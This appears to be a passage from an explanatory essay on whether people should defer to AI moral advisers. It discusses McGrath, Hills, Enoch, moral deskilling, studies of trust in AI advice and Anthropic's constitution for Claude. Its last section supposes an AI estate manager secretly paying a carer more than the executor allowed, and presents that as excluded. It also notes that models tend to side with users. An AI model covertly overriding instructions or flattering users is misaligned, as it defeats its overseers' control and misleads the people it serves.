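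In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), the philosopher Sarah McGrath sees this lack of an independent check as a difference between moral advisers and other experts such as weather forecasters, whose predictions anyone can compare with the weather. Whether the siblings are still on speaking terms in ten years won't settle whether the division was fair, since they might get on well because one of them quietly accepted too little.

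### Taking a moral view on trust

Even if the siblings could identify a better judge, some philosophers think it would be a mistake simply to adopt its verdict. They object to pure moral deference, where the other sibling knows all the facts and accepts 165,000 as fair just because the AI says so. If the sibling instead believes the AI about the wages of home carers and then works out what is fair, the deference is only about facts.

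In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), McGrath notes that people happily defer to experts about chemistry, but that it seems odd if someone's only reason for thinking that eating meat is wrong is that a reliable friend says so. McGrath thinks this should trouble moral realists, who believe in moral facts, because they have to explain why people shouldn't learn those facts from experts the way they learn other facts.

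Alison Hills explains the oddness in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Testimony can give a person moral knowledge without giving them this ability. Suppose the other sibling accepts the figure of 165,000 on trust. A cousin who was paid a small wage for nursing an uncle then asks what would be fair in that family. The sibling doesn't know which features of the first case produced the figure. Hills also thinks that a right action has full moral worth only when the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

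David Enoch gives the opposing argument in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). In his main example, a man has repeatedly supported wars that he later judged unjustified, while a friend has been better at telling which wars were justified. When another war approaches, the man finds the case for it convincing and the friend doesn't. Enoch argues that the man should defer to his friend, because he ought to reduce the risk of wronging other people.

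The same reasoning applies to the house. Suppose the other sibling would treat the carer fairly six times out of ten without help, and eight times out of ten by following a better judge. Refusing to defer would double the risk of treating the carer unfairly, from 20 to 40 per cent. Enoch can admit that the sibling loses some understanding by deferring. But the carer would suffer from the sibling's mistakes, and it would be self-indulgent to put the carer at greater risk for the sake of one's own moral development.

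Enoch seems right about decisions that affect other people and can't wait until the person deciding understands the reasons. But the siblings often don't have to choose between deferring and understanding. Hills allows people to treat what others say as advice, which they examine and try to understand for themselves. The other sibling could provisionally accept the AI's figure, ask for the reasoning, and look for a faulty step.

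Enoch's argument also works only if the person can tell who the better judge is. His example suggests one way to tell, because the man compares his friend's judgments with the views he himself reached later, when he knew more. The siblings could check an AI's record in a similar way. If people who rejected its advice about family money usually came to agree with it after hearing both sides and cooling down, that would be some evidence in its favour, though weaker if the same AI had spent that time persuading them.

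### Losing the ability to judge

People who regularly defer to a judge with nothing at stake might become less able to judge for themselves, even if deferring once might reduce the risk of a mistake. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* bases this argument on Adam Smith, whom it reads as saying that people train their conscience through the effort of imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. The essay argues that someone who asks a chatbot what to do skips that effort, and compares this to sending somebody else to the gym and expecting to become stronger.

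One of the essay's examples is a judge who leaves sentencing to software and so never develops the self-command that comes from struggling with hard cases. Another is a parent whose child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. An AI could explain property and fairness very clearly, but the parent's clumsy attempt draws on knowledge of this child and this family, and it teaches both parent and child something. The essay has no objection to AI explaining why the ocean is salty.

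The essay describes a plausible danger but gives no measurements of how much ability people lose. It also makes Smith's theory sound more solitary than it is. Smith thought people learn to judge themselves from the reactions of real onlookers, so consulting someone else can't always corrupt conscience. Asking a neighbour whether one has been unfair can be part of moral practice, and asking an AI could be too, if the person then considers whether the answer is right.

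Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, discuss the same danger, which they call moral deskilling, in connection with Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed software. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers had objected that its users would be too passive because they would only have to accept or reject its advice. They preferred an AI that helps people reason by questioning them, as Socrates did. Liu and colleagues agree that users needn't understand how the advice follows from their values, but reply that nobody has to accept it passively. Users can reject it, ignore it or ask for a second opinion, and they remain responsible for what they do.

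To illustrate this, Liu and colleagues use Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying home with his mother. Sartre thought that such a person can't escape the decision by asking for advice, because he has to choose whom to ask and usually has some idea of what that person will say. A sibling who wanted a larger share could likewise ask one AI after another until one agreed, using plenty of judgment to get that answer rather than to find out what was fair.

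People who always follow advice can get out of practice at judging for themselves, even if they are free to reject it. A driver who always follows the navigation system may forget the way home. How much this matters depends on how often people ask. Most people divide a parent's house only once or twice, so they have little skill to lose, but someone who asks an AI every evening whether they were unkind to a colleague has more. One sensible precaution is for siblings dividing a house to each write down a figure and the reasons for it before asking. They would then have done some of the work themselves, and could see exactly where the AI disagreed.

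### How people respond to moral advice from AI

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The advice came from Appiah and from the language model GPT-4o. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

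Simon Myers and Jim Everett reached an apparently opposite result in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). In four studies with a total of 2,604 participants, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They also trusted any adviser, human or AI, less for giving utilitarian advice, such as to sacrifice one person to save several. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

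Both results can be true. Dillion and colleagues asked mainly about the quality of written advice, while Myers and Everett asked people what they thought of an adviser they knew to be an AI. Someone might admire a paragraph and then trust it less after learning that an AI wrote it.

The type of work also matters. Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants attributed fewer ulterior motives to an AI than to a human, also asked whether people would buy from companies that used one or the other to uphold ethical rules. In their first experiment, 259 people read about a maker of athletic shoes. Their average intention to buy was 4.88 on a seven-point scale if an AI checked the company's suppliers and 4.53 if an executive did. The AI had a similar advantage among 396 Australian students who read about milk or T-shirts.

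The final experiment compared upholding rules with making them. Its 302 participants read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Some learned that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them. Others learned that it needed someone to decide what its standards should be. Participants then rated on a slider whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, where 100 was the strongest preference for the AI, and explained their answers.

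| | Applying existing rules | Deciding on the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average preference for AI | 46.9 | 34.5 |
| Mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives | 35% | 18% |
| Said moral matters need a human | 33% | 52% |

People were more willing to accept an AI that applied rules, as Nyilasy and colleagues had predicted. But both averages were below 50, so participants leaned towards the human even for that work. In the earlier experiments, each person had read about only one agent. An AI's lack of a stake therefore seems to count in its favour, but not enough to outweigh people's other doubts when they compare it directly with a human.

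None of these experiments shows whether anyone's trust was justified. Participants who rated GPT-4o's advice as more "correct" were giving their opinion, and may have been responding to its tone or length. People also tend to give higher ratings to a model that takes their side. Their distrust doesn't show that advice is bad either, since they may reject good advice because it comes from an AI. To measure accuracy, researchers would need an independent standard of what is right, which is as hard for them to find as it is for the siblings.

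### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers also have to decide how far an AI should act on its own moral judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. The company hopes Claude will be ethical and not merely follow a list of rules, but for now it asks Claude to put more weight on not undermining legitimate human oversight than on acting on its own ethical views.

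Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect, so a model might have mistaken values without realising it. People can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to know when its judgment should override theirs. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to express disagreement openly and allows it to refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but does not want it to resist correction by deception or sabotage.

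Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but it should keep strongly to conventional behaviour when it acts. If a conclusion it reaches seriously conflicts with values most people share, it should suspect that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems.

Suppose an AI following these principles manages the estate's bank account. It is convinced that the carer should receive 165,000, but the executor tells it to pay 150,000. It could explain why it thinks the payment is unfair, and might refuse to pay if the injustice seemed serious enough, but it could not secretly send the carer the other 15,000.

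This is like Enoch's argument, with the AI as the one who defers. An AI that can't show it is the better judge should avoid imposing its mistakes on others. If its confidence is misplaced, it could end up like Williams's alien rulers. Anthropic admits that under this policy Claude will sometimes hold back when acting on its own judgment would have been right. The company expects to allow its models more independence as people find better ways to establish trust.

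A critic could object that the policy gives the final say to people who do have stakes. The executor may be a friend of the other sibling, and Anthropic earns money from Claude. Anthropic says it isn't asking for blind obedience, even to itself, and Claude's freedom to object and refuse offers some protection. But a refusal wouldn't stop a biased executor from making the payment without Claude. The carer would then need a court, or someone else with the power to overrule the executor.
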